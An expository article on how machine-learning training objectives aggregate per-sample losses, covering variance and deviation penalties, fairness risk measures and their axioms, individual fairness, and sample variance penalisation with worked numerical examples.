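# Per-instance loss aggregation: controlling how unevenly a model's loss falls on individual samples

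## The average loss and what it hides

In machine learning, per-instance loss aggregation is the step that combines a model's errors on individual examples into the single number that training minimises. That number is almost always the plain average, which is easy to compute and well understood, but can be low even when the errors on a few examples are very large. Researchers in statistics, finance and algorithmic fairness have therefore proposed objectives that also respond to how unevenly the errors fall. Some penalise the variance of the errors, some average only the worst cases, and some train against unfavourable reweightings of the data. Several of these came from work unrelated to fairness. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, pointed out that such objectives in effect treat each example as its own group, so they are related to methods that try to equalise error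 between groups such as men and women.

### Losses, risk and the training sample

Here, a model is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of repayment. A sample is one case together with the right answer. The loss is a non-negative number that measures how far the prediction was from that answer. If a model predicts 0.7 for a loan that the borrower repaid, coded as 1, the squared loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Running a model on n samples gives n losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, which make up the model's loss vector.

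Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a given class of models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training samples. The aim is a small risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population the samples come from. Nobody knows the population's distribution, so the risk can't be computed and ERM uses the training average instead. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, state the assumption that makes this reasonable: the training samples are independent draws from the same population as the test cases. Even then, an unlucky draw can mislead. The training average also tends to underestimate the chosen model's risk, because ERM chooses the model for its low training losses. In the extreme case, a model reproduces its training answers exactly, so every training loss is zero, but it does badly on new cases. Similarly, evenly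 spread losses in training do not guarantee evenly spread losses in the population.

Holland and Tanabe trace the practice of minimising expected loss to the statistician Abraham Wald, who framed a wide class of statistical problems this way in 1939, and then to the learning theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. That theory dealt with zero-one losses. When a loss can only be 0 or 1, its mean determines its whole distribution. Two classifiers that each get 10 samples wrong in 100 therefore have the same loss vector up to reordering, and the average hides only which samples are misclassified. With losses that can take any value, like the squared loss, two vectors can have the same average but very different distributions.

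### Two models on ten samples

Suppose model P has a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten samples and 1.1 on the other two, while model Q has a loss of 0.4 on all ten.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Median loss | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0 |
| Largest loss | 1.1 | 0.4 |

(For P's standard deviation: eight losses lie 0.2 below the mean and two lie 0.8 above it, so the squared distances average 0.16, whose root is 0.4.)

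Compared with Q, P lowers the loss on eight samples by 0.3 each and raises it on two by 0.7 each. ERM picks P because its average loss is 0.1 lower. If the losses are sums of money that one bank pays out across ten accounts, P is the better model, since only the total matters to the bank. This is much less obvious if the samples are ten patients and the loss is harm to each of them, because the eight who gain do not compensate the two who lose.

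Holland and Tanabe note that a small average loss also doesn't guarantee good performance after the data have shifted, resilience to rare catastrophes, or accuracy on rare classes. For example, a classifier that never predicts a class making up 1 per cent of the data can have an error rate of only 1 per cent, even though it gets every member of that class wrong.

### Aggregators and deviation measures

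Most of the design effort in this area has gone into the loss on a single sample. In *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022) distinguish this individual loss from the aggregate loss, which combines the individual values. They describe the prevalent practice as choosing an individual loss and then averaging. They use "aggregator" for combining functions based on the rank order of the losses. Here, the term is slightly broader, and an aggregator R is any function that turns a loss vector, or a list of group averages, into the single number to be minimised. The mean, the largest loss and the median are all aggregators. The largest loss favours Q, while the median favours P even more strongly than the mean does.

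Many of the alternatives to the mean have the form

R(ℓ) = mean(ℓ) + λ · D(ℓ),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the price of unevenness and D is a deviation measure: a function that is zero when all losses are equal and positive otherwise. The idea comes from finance, where Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, follow it back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing portfolios by their mean and variance. The standard definition of D is more demanding than "zero if equal, positive if not". Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, in *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis*, also require that adding a constant to every outcome leaves D unchanged, that multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies D by the same number, and that the deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the deviations. The standard deviation passes all of these tests. The variance does not, since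 doubling every loss quadruples it, though people often call a penalty on the standard deviation a "variance penalty" anyway.

If D is the standard deviation, model P scores 0.3 + 0.4λ and model Q scores 0.4 for every λ. Q has the better (lower) score when λ exceeds 0.25.

That threshold depends on the choice of D. Rockafellar and colleagues wanted measures that could treat ups and downs differently, and for losses it is natural to count only the excess above the mean. The upper semideviation is the root mean square of these excesses, with losses below the mean counted as zero. It is about 0.36 for P, which moves the switch to λ ≈ 0.28. If D is instead the gap between the largest loss and the mean, it is 0.8 for P and the switch is at λ = 0.125. With this D, the objective at λ = 1 equals the largest loss. A value such as λ = 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which deviation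 measure was used.

Mean-deviation objectives are also not monotone in general, as Han and colleagues note, so a model can have an equal or higher loss on every sample and still score better. Suppose a third model has a loss of 1.1 on each of the ten samples. It does no better than P on any sample and much worse on eight, yet its standard deviation is zero. Its score is therefore 1.1, while P's is 0.3 + 0.4λ, so the third model scores better for any λ above 2. One can rule this out by choosing D and λ so that the penalty λD never exceeds the gap between the largest loss and the mean, but using the standard deviation as D does not guarantee this by itself.

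A less extreme version of the trap occurs in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, discuss the "uniform model", which performs equally poorly for everyone. If the targets are 0 or 1 and the loss is squared error, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every sample, so its losses are perfectly even although it has learned nothing. They drop the weight λ and minimise the standard deviation only among models whose average loss does not exceed a ceiling. If the ceiling is the lowest attainable average and the only choices are P and Q, this rule returns P. The rule helps when many models have nearly the same low average loss but spread it differently across samples. This may well be true of large model classes, but it can't be assumed.

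### The same losses in two groupings

Fairness research usually concerns groups rather than individuals. A group's risk is the average loss over its samples, and the overall average loss is the mean of the group risks weighted by group size.

Suppose the two samples on which P does badly form one group and the other eight form another. The group risks are then 1.1 and 0.1. If we instead split the same ten samples into two groups of five, with one of the hard samples in each, both group risks are (4 × 0.1 + 1.1)/5 = 0.3. An auditor who sees only group risks would report an elevenfold gap in the first case and no gap in the second, even though every individual loss is the same in both.

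Q has group risks of 0.4 under either split, and under any other. Evening out individual losses is therefore attractive when the training data lacks the sensitive attribute, and Wang and colleagues build their method on this idea. If nobody knows which attribute will matter later, the safe course is to equalize group risks under every possible split, which requires the individual losses to be (nearly) equal.

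P's variance of 0.16 is the sum of a part between groups, computed as if every member had the group's average loss, and a part within groups. In the first grouping all of the variance lies between the groups, and in the second all of it lies within them. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, split inequality indices from economics in the same way, computing them on the benefits people receive from an algorithm's decisions. One of their examples also has ten people, in three groups, and a classifier that accepts exactly half of each group. But the classifier rejects two of the five people who deserved acceptance and accepts two of the five who did not, and its accuracy ranges from 25 to 100 per cent across the groups. In experiments they found that methods designed to close gaps between groups could increase the inequality within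 them, sometimes enough to make total inequality higher than under ordinary training. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) applies the split to the exposure that providers receive, where two groups can have the same mean exposure even though it is distributed very unequally among their members.

The order of averaging and taking the maximum therefore matters. Taking the largest of P's individual losses gives 1.1, whereas averaging within the two groups of five first and then taking the larger group risk gives 0.3. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) draws this distinction for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of the losses. It also notes that outcomes are partly random, so one observed loss may not equal a person's expected loss. Perhaps each of the ten people had a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 1.1 under model P, in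 which case everyone's expected loss was 0.3 and two of them were unlucky. Or perhaps the same two people would get 1.1 every time. Most people would call only the second case unfair, but neither a single loss vector nor an objective computed from it can distinguish the two.

### Two reasons to care about spread

One reason to penalise spread, even if it doesn't matter who bears the losses, is that a widely spread loss makes the training average a poor estimate of the risk. For a model fixed in advance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n samples lies within σ/√(nδ) of the population risk, where σ is the population standard deviation of the loss. With σ = 0.4, n = 10 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.4. P's lead over Q is only 0.1, so ten samples cannot establish that P is better even on average. Preferring Q would be a reasonable bet on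 the more predictable model, although ten equal losses do not prove that Q's losses are equal in the population.

With 1,000 samples and the same proportions, the margin falls to 0.04. P's risk is then at most 0.34 at the same confidence level, so estimation error no longer gives a reason to prefer Q. If the penalty on spread is meant to account for estimation error, λ should shrink roughly as 1/√n.

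The other reason to control the spread is that the spread is itself the harm. If two people in ten have a loss of 1.1, a sample of 1,000 with the same proportion has 200 such people. More data doesn't make this less harmful, so it gives no reason to reduce λ. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives this as a reason to replace expected loss with an aggregator that controls the upper tail, which can make performance more consistent across individuals even when nobody has recorded their sensitive characteristics. Holland and Tanabe likewise discuss variance control and fairness separately. Wang and colleagues use an objective much like the ones from estimation theory, but say explicitly that their motivation is different.

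The two purposes also call for different tests. If the aim is a better estimate, a method works if it lowers the average loss on new data, even if the losses remain as uneven as before. If the aim is fairness, the test is how losses on new data are distributed across individuals or the relevant groups, since a lower average doesn't show that the method is fairer.

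## From group risks to one group per sample

Williamson and Menon began with groups and treated individual samples as a special case. Many earlier fairness objectives worked only for a sensitive feature with two values, such as man or woman, or led to non-convex training problems, in which an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Williamson and Menon wanted an objective that also covers features with many values or continuous ones, such as income, and stays convex whenever the underlying loss is convex.

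### Equal group risks

Let S be the sensitive feature and L_s the group risk of the people with S = s. Let L be the group risk of a person picked at random. L takes the value L_s with probability equal to that group's share of the population, so its mean is the ordinary risk. Williamson and Menon define a model as perfectly fair if L is constant, meaning that all groups have the same risk. With zero-one loss, this means equal error rates. This definition differs from demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive feature. For example, a lender's model can make mistakes equally often for men and women and still accept a much larger share of the men.

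Since no finite training sample can guarantee exact equality on new cases, they call a model approximately fair if D(L) is below some tolerance ε, where D is a deviation measure. The training objective is then

mean(L) + λ · D(L),

which is the mean-deviation form of the previous section with group risks in place of individual losses. For two groups, with the standard deviation as D, they give D(L) = ½|L₀ − L₁|. This holds only when the groups are equally large. If one group has share p of the population, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) · |L₀ − L₁|. Model P, with group risks of 1.1 for two samples and 0.1 for the other eight, therefore has a deviation of 0.4, not 0.5.

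The difference matters more for small minorities. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, the factor is about 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the penalty on a given gap is a fifth of what it would be between groups of equal size. Williamson and Menon allow a designer to weight the groups equally whatever their size, and then the factor of 0.5 is correct. But equal weighting also changes the average being minimised, which for model P rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

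### Seven axioms

Not every function of the group risks is a sensible objective. Williamson and Menon reserve the name "fairness risk measure" for an aggregator R that satisfies seven axioms. Their reasons for each axiom are given below, where Z and Z′ are the group risks of two models and C is a constant.

- F1, convexity: R((1 − t)Z + tZ′) ≤ (1 − t)R(Z) + tR(Z′) for t between 0 and 1. Without it, one could lower the total score just by splitting the population into parts and scoring them separately.
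- F2, positive homogeneity: R(0) = 0, and R(cZ) = cR(Z) for c > 0. Measuring the loss in pence instead of pounds should not change which model wins. They consider this the one axiom that is desirable but not essential.
- F3, monotonicity: if no group's risk is higher in Z than in Z′, then R(Z) ≤ R(Z′). Lowering every group's risk should not make the score worse.
- F4, lower semicontinuity: the set of all Z with R(Z) ≤ C is closed. This is a technical condition that avoids trouble with limits.
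- F5, translation invariance: R(Z + C) = R(Z) + C. Adding the same amount to every group's risk raises the average but leaves the unfairness as it was.
- F6, aversity: R(Z) is greater than the mean of Z unless Z is constant. Any departure from equal risks has to cost something.
- F7, law invariance: R depends only on the distribution of Z. If two equally large groups swap risks, the score stays the same.

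F7 is more debatable than the paper suggests. Someone who thinks a historically disadvantaged group deserves priority would reject it, and the paper's option of weighting some groups more heavily is a way around it.

The first five axioms define the coherent risk measures that Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in finance in 1999. Williamson and Menon take the mathematics from that literature and claim novelty only for the application to fairness. Speicher and colleagues had instead started from axioms for inequality indices. Williamson and Menon show that one can build an inequality measure from a risk measure and vice versa, though not every desirable property carries over.

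Some familiar aggregators fail at least one axiom. All six in this table satisfy F5 and F7.

| Aggregator | Convex | Positively homogeneous | Monotone | Averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Median | no | yes | yes | no |
| Largest value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean + variance | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mean + 2 × standard deviation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean + upper semideviation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

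### Which deviation measures are safe

The table's last column suggests a recipe: start with the mean and add a deviation measure. The theorem behind this recipe comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*. They call a risk measure regular if it satisfies F1, F4 and F6 and assigns the value C to a constant C. A regular deviation measure satisfies F1 and F4, is zero for constants and is positive otherwise. The equations

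R(Z) = mean(Z) + D(Z) and D(Z) = R(Z) − mean(Z)

then pair each regular risk measure with exactly one regular deviation measure. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. The mean is linear and continuous, so adding or subtracting it preserves both convexity and lower semicontinuity. R(C) = C turns into D(C) = 0, and aversity turns into D(Z) > 0. Rockafellar and colleagues had earlier proved a version for positively homogeneous measures.

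Rockafellar and Uryasev show that R is monotone if and only if D(Z) ≤ max(Z) − mean(Z) for every Z, so the safeguard from the previous section is necessary as well as sufficient for monotonicity. It is necessary because Z never exceeds the constant max(Z), so a monotone R must give R(Z) ≤ max(Z). The same condition applies to λD, which is itself a deviation measure, and a large enough λ will violate it.

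The mean plus standard deviation is convex, although Williamson and Menon state that it fails F1, convexity. The standard deviation is, up to a constant factor, the length of the vector of deviations from the mean, and lengths obey the triangle inequality. Rockafellar and Uryasev list the mean plus λ standard deviations as a regular risk measure. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*, use it as a prominent example of a measure that is convex but not monotone.

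It fails axiom F3, as the earlier model with a loss of 1.1 on every sample showed. Two equally large groups are enough to produce the failure. With λ = 2, the risks (0, 1) score 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the worse risks (1, 1) score 1.

Williamson and Menon's practical worry about the standard deviation still holds after the correction. They rely on F1 and F3 together to make the objective convex in the model's parameters, which is what matters in training. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the first group's risk is θ² and the second group's risk is always 1. Both risks are convex in θ. With λ = 2, the objective is 1.5 at θ = 0 but only 1 at θ = 1 and θ = −1, so it has two separate minima and is not convex. Moving from θ = 0 to either minimum raises the first group's risk from 0 to 1 and leaves the second group's risk unchanged.

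How large can λ be before this happens? The hardest case for Rockafellar and Uryasev's condition is one where the smallest group has a low risk and all the others share a higher one. If the smallest group has share p and the gap is g, the standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)), while the maximum exceeds the mean by only pg. The objective is therefore monotone exactly when

λ ≤ √(p/(1 − p)).

The limit on λ is 1 for two equal groups and 0.5 for two groups of sizes two and eight. For n groups of equal size it is 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.03 for a thousand groups. A λ that is safe when the groups are men and women can therefore be far too large for a thousand small groups. The limit shrinks at roughly the same rate as a penalty meant only to account for estimation error. With the upper semideviation, any λ up to 1 is safe for any number of groups, because the root mean square of the excesses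 can't be greater than the largest excess.

### Making the groups smaller

We have so far treated the number of groups as given, but the axioms don't limit it. We can split the ten samples from the previous section, where model P has a loss of 0.1 on eight and 1.1 on two, into smaller and smaller groups.

| Grouping | P's group risks | Standard deviation | P's score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
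| One group of ten | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two groups of five, each with one hard sample | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each five split into a pair with the hard sample and a trio without it | 0.6, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Ten groups of one | 0.1 eight times, 1.1 twice | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Model Q has a loss of 0.4 on every sample, so it scores 0.4 in every row. P wins under the first three groupings and loses under the last, although no individual loss has changed. (The limit on λ for ten equal groups is 1/3, so this isn't a failure of monotonicity.)

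In the last row, each group contains one sample, so the group's risk is that sample's loss. R therefore acts directly on the loss vector ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, with weight 1/n on each entry, and the formula no longer contains group labels. F7 now means that the order of the samples doesn't matter. Any aggregator that satisfies Williamson and Menon's axioms for groups can therefore also be used for samples.

They reach the same result through continuous features. If no two people in a sample have the same income, grouping by income puts each person in a group of one. (They write that every instance is in "the same group", evidently meaning its own group.) Using conditional value-at-risk as the aggregator then gives an objective that other researchers had already proposed for robust classification.

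Besides shrinking the groups, the last step replaces each group's expected loss with a single observed loss. In the population, the risk at a given income is an expected loss, averaged over everyone with that income and over the chance element in their outcomes. If model P's high losses are pure chance, so that everyone's expected loss is 0.3, the model is perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition. Yet the standard deviation of the sample losses approaches 0.4 as the sample grows, because more data does not remove the variance within groups. The per-sample objective therefore also penalises variation due to chance, and in general it does not estimate the group objective for very small groups.

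Unevenness inside groups can also be addressed without splitting them. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) evaluates each unit of a system by a risk measure, which need not be the average, and then penalises the units' deviations from their weighted average risk. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses a similar two-level construction for classifiers. If the inner measure is the largest loss, model P's two groups of five each have a risk of 1.1 instead of 0.3, so the group risks now reflect the hard samples. For a group of one, the choice of inner measure makes no difference, as long as the measure of a constant is that constant.

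### The precedents in Remark 7

Williamson and Menon link group risks to individual samples in their Remark 7, which is a short comment on the form of the objectives, not a theorem. They name four earlier works there that aggregate per-instance losses using something other than the expectation.

Three of the four fit it well. Maurer and Pontil (2009) penalise the estimated standard deviation of the losses to improve performance on new data. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, study distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against unfavourable reweightings of the sample. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2018), in *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization*, let an adversary choose the distribution but penalise it for moving away from the observed one. They show that a large class of such problems is essentially equivalent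 to trading off mean against variance. They also find that a small amount of robustness always lowers the average reward in the sample, but that the reduction in variance is an order of magnitude larger.

*Vicinal risk minimization* (2001), by Olivier Chapelle and colleagues, differs from the other work in this section. It replaces each training point with a small cloud of nearby points and minimises the average loss over the clouds. This changes the data that enter the average but adds no penalty for uneven losses.

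### Similar treatment is a different requirement

In the fairness literature, "individual fairness" usually means treating similar people similarly, which is different from treating each person as a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets this requirement for classifiers. Someone must first supply a distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, for how much two people differ with respect to the task. The classifier gives each person a probability distribution over decisions, and the statistical distance between two people's distributions must not exceed d(x, y). For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 0.1.

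This condition does not depend on the correct answer, so it neither implies equal losses nor follows from them. A model that predicts a 0.7 chance of repayment for every applicant treats everyone identically, but its squared loss is 0.09 for those who repay and 0.49 for those who default. Conversely, if one of two nearly identical applicants repays and the other defaults, a model that predicts both outcomes exactly has zero loss on each but treats them as differently as possible.

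Individual fairness is connected to robust optimisation, though through a different kind of adversary. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed one. That distance is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each movement weighted by how dissimilar the two people are. Moving probability from a person to a similar person adds little to the distance, so the model must also do well on people who resemble those in the sample.

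They assign zero cost to changing only a person's sensitive attribute and whatever that change causes. In one of their examples, gender affects education and both affect income. A man with education 1 and income 1 (in arbitrary units) has a counterfactual female "twin" with education 0 and income −2. Their differences in education and income add up to 4, but their causally fair distance is zero. For linear causal models and suitable losses, the worst-case objective reduces to the largest loss among each person's twins, averaged over the sample, plus a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the remaining features.

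In tests on census data (Adult), criminal justice data (COMPAS) and synthetic data, Ehyaei and colleagues measured how often a person had a sufficiently similar counterpart who got a different decision. Their method had the lowest rate of the methods compared, with slightly lower accuracy than ERM. It needs much more information than a penalty on the loss vector, since someone has to know or estimate how the features cause one another. But it also covers people who are not in the sample, such as a woman's hypothetical male counterpart, which an adversary who can only reweight the observed samples cannot do.

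### When some outcomes are harder to predict

Equal losses are harder to defend as an ideal when some people's outcomes are less predictable than others'. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay, the other half repay with probability 0.5, and a model can tell which half an applicant belongs to. The best predictions are 1 and 0.5, with expected squared losses of 0 and 0.25. No model can get the second half's expected loss below 0.25, so equalising the losses requires doing worse on the first half, as the uniform model does by predicting 0.5 for everyone.

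By Williamson and Menon's definition, the useless model is perfectly fair and the accurate one is not. Their axioms are more sensible here, because they require the aggregator to be monotone, and a monotone aggregator never scores the useless model better. The largest loss is the same for both models, but the mean plus λ standard deviations is lower for the useless one once λ exceeds 1.

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, object more generally to equality as the goal. They argue that an unequal distribution of benefits can be preferable to an equal one, even when some people get less under it, if it gives higher overall welfare and lower risk, so they propose evaluating algorithms with measures of social welfare from economics. Neither of the two philosophical positions that Williamson and Menon connect to their framework aims at equality for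 its own sake. John Harsanyi's principle is to maximise the average outcome, and John Rawls's is to maximise the outcome for the worst-off. Williamson and Menon cite a 2005 experiment by Stefan Traub and colleagues in which a position between these two fitted people's attitudes best.

Penalising uneven losses across single samples creates a further difficulty, even if all people are alike. Suppose every applicant repays with probability 0.9, and a model predicts the same probability q for all of them. Everyone then has the same expected loss, so a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. With squared loss, the average is lowest at q = 0.9, where the observed loss is 0.01 for those who repay and 0.81 for those who default. A penalty on the standard deviation of these losses pulls q towards 0.5, where the two are equal. If the penalty has weight λ, the minimum lies at q = 0.9 − 0.3λ, until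 q reaches 0.5. With λ = 1, the model would predict a 60 per cent chance of repayment for people who repay 90 per cent of the time.

Still, hard-to-predict outcomes are not always a matter of chance. A lender may have long credit histories for some applicants and almost nothing on others, and could reduce the model's loss on the second group by collecting better data. A more plausible ideal would therefore be to equalise avoidable loss, the amount by which a person's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable for them. For squared loss, that minimum is p(1 − p), where p is the person's true chance of repaying, but a training sample usually contains only one outcome per person, which is not enough to work out p.

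## Penalising the variance of the losses

Learning theorists began to penalise variance because ERM ranks models by their average training loss as if all these averages were equally reliable. The Chebyshev margin from the first section accounts for the spread of the losses, but it grows quickly with the required confidence and depends on the population standard deviation, which is unknown. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) proved a bound without these drawbacks and turned it into a training method, sample variance penalisation (SVP).

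### Three margins of error

Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, that the n samples are independent, and that someone fixed the model before seeing them. Each of the following bounds then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is

risk − average ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This margin is the same for every model. Bennett's inequality takes the population variance V of the loss into account:

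risk − average ≤ √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

No loss between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 1/4, and at V = 1/4 the square root is exactly Hoeffding's margin. At V = 0 only the last term remains, and it falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Since V is unknown, though, nobody can compute this margin from data. The empirical Bernstein bound replaces V with the sample variance Vₙ, which is the sum of squared distances from the average divided by n − 1:

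risk − average ≤ √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Audibert and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind, and Maurer and Pontil improved its constant slightly. The margins below are for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Bennett (population variance) | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| Empirical Bernstein (sample variance) | 0.017 | 0.052 |

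So the empirical Bernstein margin is less than half of Hoeffding's when the losses are nearly equal, and a third larger when they are as spread out as possible. At this sample size, the two margins are equal when the sample variance is about 0.12. With 51 samples or fewer, Hoeffding's margin is smaller even if the sample variance is zero, because the empirical Bernstein margin includes the term with the factor 7/3. With 10,000 samples and a sample variance of 0.01, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0036 and Hoeffding's is 0.012.

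For a two-sided interval that fails with probability α, the half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(4/α)/n), as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes in a comparison with newer intervals derived from betting strategies. At α = 0.05 this is about 2.96σ/√n. The usual normal approximation gives 1.96σ/√n but has no guarantee for finite samples.

### How the proof works

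The proof starts from Bennett's inequality and replaces the unknown √V with something computable. Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√V ≤ √Vₙ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

The proof uses the quantity nVₙ, which can fall by at most 1 when a single loss is changed. The squares of the largest possible drops for each sample add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nVₙ. So when the sample variance is small, no single sample can have much influence on it. Maurer had earlier proved a concentration inequality for such "self-bounding" quantities. Here it implies that Vₙ falls more than s below V with probability at most exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2V)). Setting this expression equal to δ and completing the square gives the bound on √V.

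Bennett's inequality and the bound on √V must now hold together. If each may fail with probability δ/2, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, which is why the final bound contains ln(2/δ). Substituting for √V gives a margin of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) · (√Vₙ + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1))) + ln(2/δ)/(3n).

Multiplying out gives the square-root term of the empirical Bernstein bound and an extra term of at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Adding Bennett's ⅓ to this 2 gives the coefficient 7/3, so six sevenths of the last term comes from estimating the variance instead of knowing it.

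### From the bound to a training objective

Training compares many models on the same samples, so a bound for one fixed model isn't enough. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the N models. Replacing δ by δ/N makes the empirical Bernstein bound hold for all of them at once.

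One can then choose the model with the smallest upper bound on its risk. The term with 7/3 is the same for every model, so dropping it doesn't change the choice. What remains is the SVP objective:

average + λ√(Vₙ/n), with λ = √(2 ln(2N/δ)).

For 500 models and δ = 0.05, λ is about 4.5. In practice λ is tuned, and λ = 0 gives ERM. For infinite classes, Maurer and Pontil replace N with a count of how many noticeably different loss vectors the class can produce. This makes the constants larger but keeps the form of the objective the same.

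They raise an obvious objection themselves. If two models have the same training average, why reject the one with the higher variance, when its average may just as well be too high as too low? Their answer is a theorem about the model that SVP selects. Let f* be any model in the class, chosen before seeing the data, and let V* be the population variance of its loss. With λ = √(18 ln(3M/δ)), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

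risk of SVP's choice − risk of f* ≤ √(32V* ln(3M/δ)/n) + 22 ln(3M/δ)/(n − 1).

Here M is ten times the number of loss vectors needed to approximate every loss vector the class can produce on 2n samples, to within 1/n in every entry. For a finite class, M is at most 10N.

In the proof, the selected model's risk is at most its SVP score plus a small term, because the uniform bound covers every model. That model's score is no higher than the score of f*, because SVP minimises the score. The score of f* is close to its true risk if V* is small. The result therefore does not depend on the variances of the other models. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same argument for choosing decision policies from past data. If one maximises a lower confidence bound on performance, the loss relative to the best policy depends only on the estimation error at that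 best policy.

If the best model's losses have zero variance, the square-root term in the theorem vanishes. For a finite class, SVP's excess risk (its risk minus the lowest risk in the class) then falls as 1/n. This doesn't require convexity or a special kind of loss.

### A constant loss against a coin flip

Maurer and Pontil give a two-model example in which ERM's excess risk can't fall as fast as SVP's. One model has a loss of exactly 1/2 on every sample. The other's loss is either 0 or 1, with mean 1/2 + ε. The first model's loss has no variance and its mean is lower by ε, so SVP's excess risk falls as 1/n for a suitable λ.

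ERM picks the coin flip whenever its training average happens to be below 1/2. For n ≥ 1/ε², this has a probability of at least exp(−8nε²). If ε = 1/√n, the bound is exp(−8) for every n, so ERM always has at least a 0.03 per cent chance of an excess risk of 1/√n. The actual probability is often much higher. ERM picks the coin flip about 13 per cent of the time with n = 100 and ε = 0.05, and about 16 per cent of the time with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005. With n = 100, SVP with λ = 2.5 picks the coin flip only if at most 37 of the coin flip's 100 losses are 1, which happens less than once in a thousand trials when ε = 0.05.

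The comparison relies on a gap ε that shrinks as the sample grows. For any fixed ε, ERM's chance of choosing the wrong model falls exponentially with n, so the 1/√n rate describes the hardest problem at each sample size. The theorem also has large constants. For two models and δ = 0.05, its bound for SVP is about 156/(n − 1), which is uninformative below 157 samples because it exceeds 1. Maurer and Pontil say that a version for finite classes would have better constants.

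They also ran a simulation with 500 models, each with two equally likely losses, a − b and a + b. They drew the mean a uniformly from 1/4 to 3/4 and, independently, the standard deviation b uniformly from 0 to 1/4. For sample sizes from 10 to 500, they compared ERM with SVP at λ = 2.5, averaging the true risks of the chosen models over 10,000 random distributions. SVP had lower excess risk at every sample size, but they note that the gain was small relative to the best models' risk of around 1/4.

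This set-up favours SVP. About ten of the 500 models should have a risk within 0.01 of the minimum of 1/4, and their standard deviations vary widely. There is therefore usually a nearly optimal model with a low variance, but ERM does not take variance into account. A small gain under these conditions is modest evidence for the method, and the paper contains no test on real data.

### When ERM does as well or better

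SVP does worse when the better models have the larger variances. Maurer and Pontil consider this case "somewhat unnatural". They argue that if the noise comes from many independent sources, none dominant, an optimal model's loss should stay close to its mean. Their argument is plausible for a sum of small measurement errors, but much less so when the loss depends on a single yes-or-no outcome.

SVP does worse than ERM on the applicants from the previous section, who all repay with probability 0.9, because the penalty on spread pulls the prediction away from 0.9. If exactly 90 per cent of a sample repay, SVP with λ = 2.5 predicts about 0.82 at n = 100 and 0.89 at n = 10,000. Its average excess risk is roughly 0.65/n, about seven times ERM's 0.09/n. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) also say that their closely related method is less efficient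 than ERM in classical estimation with a correctly specified model.

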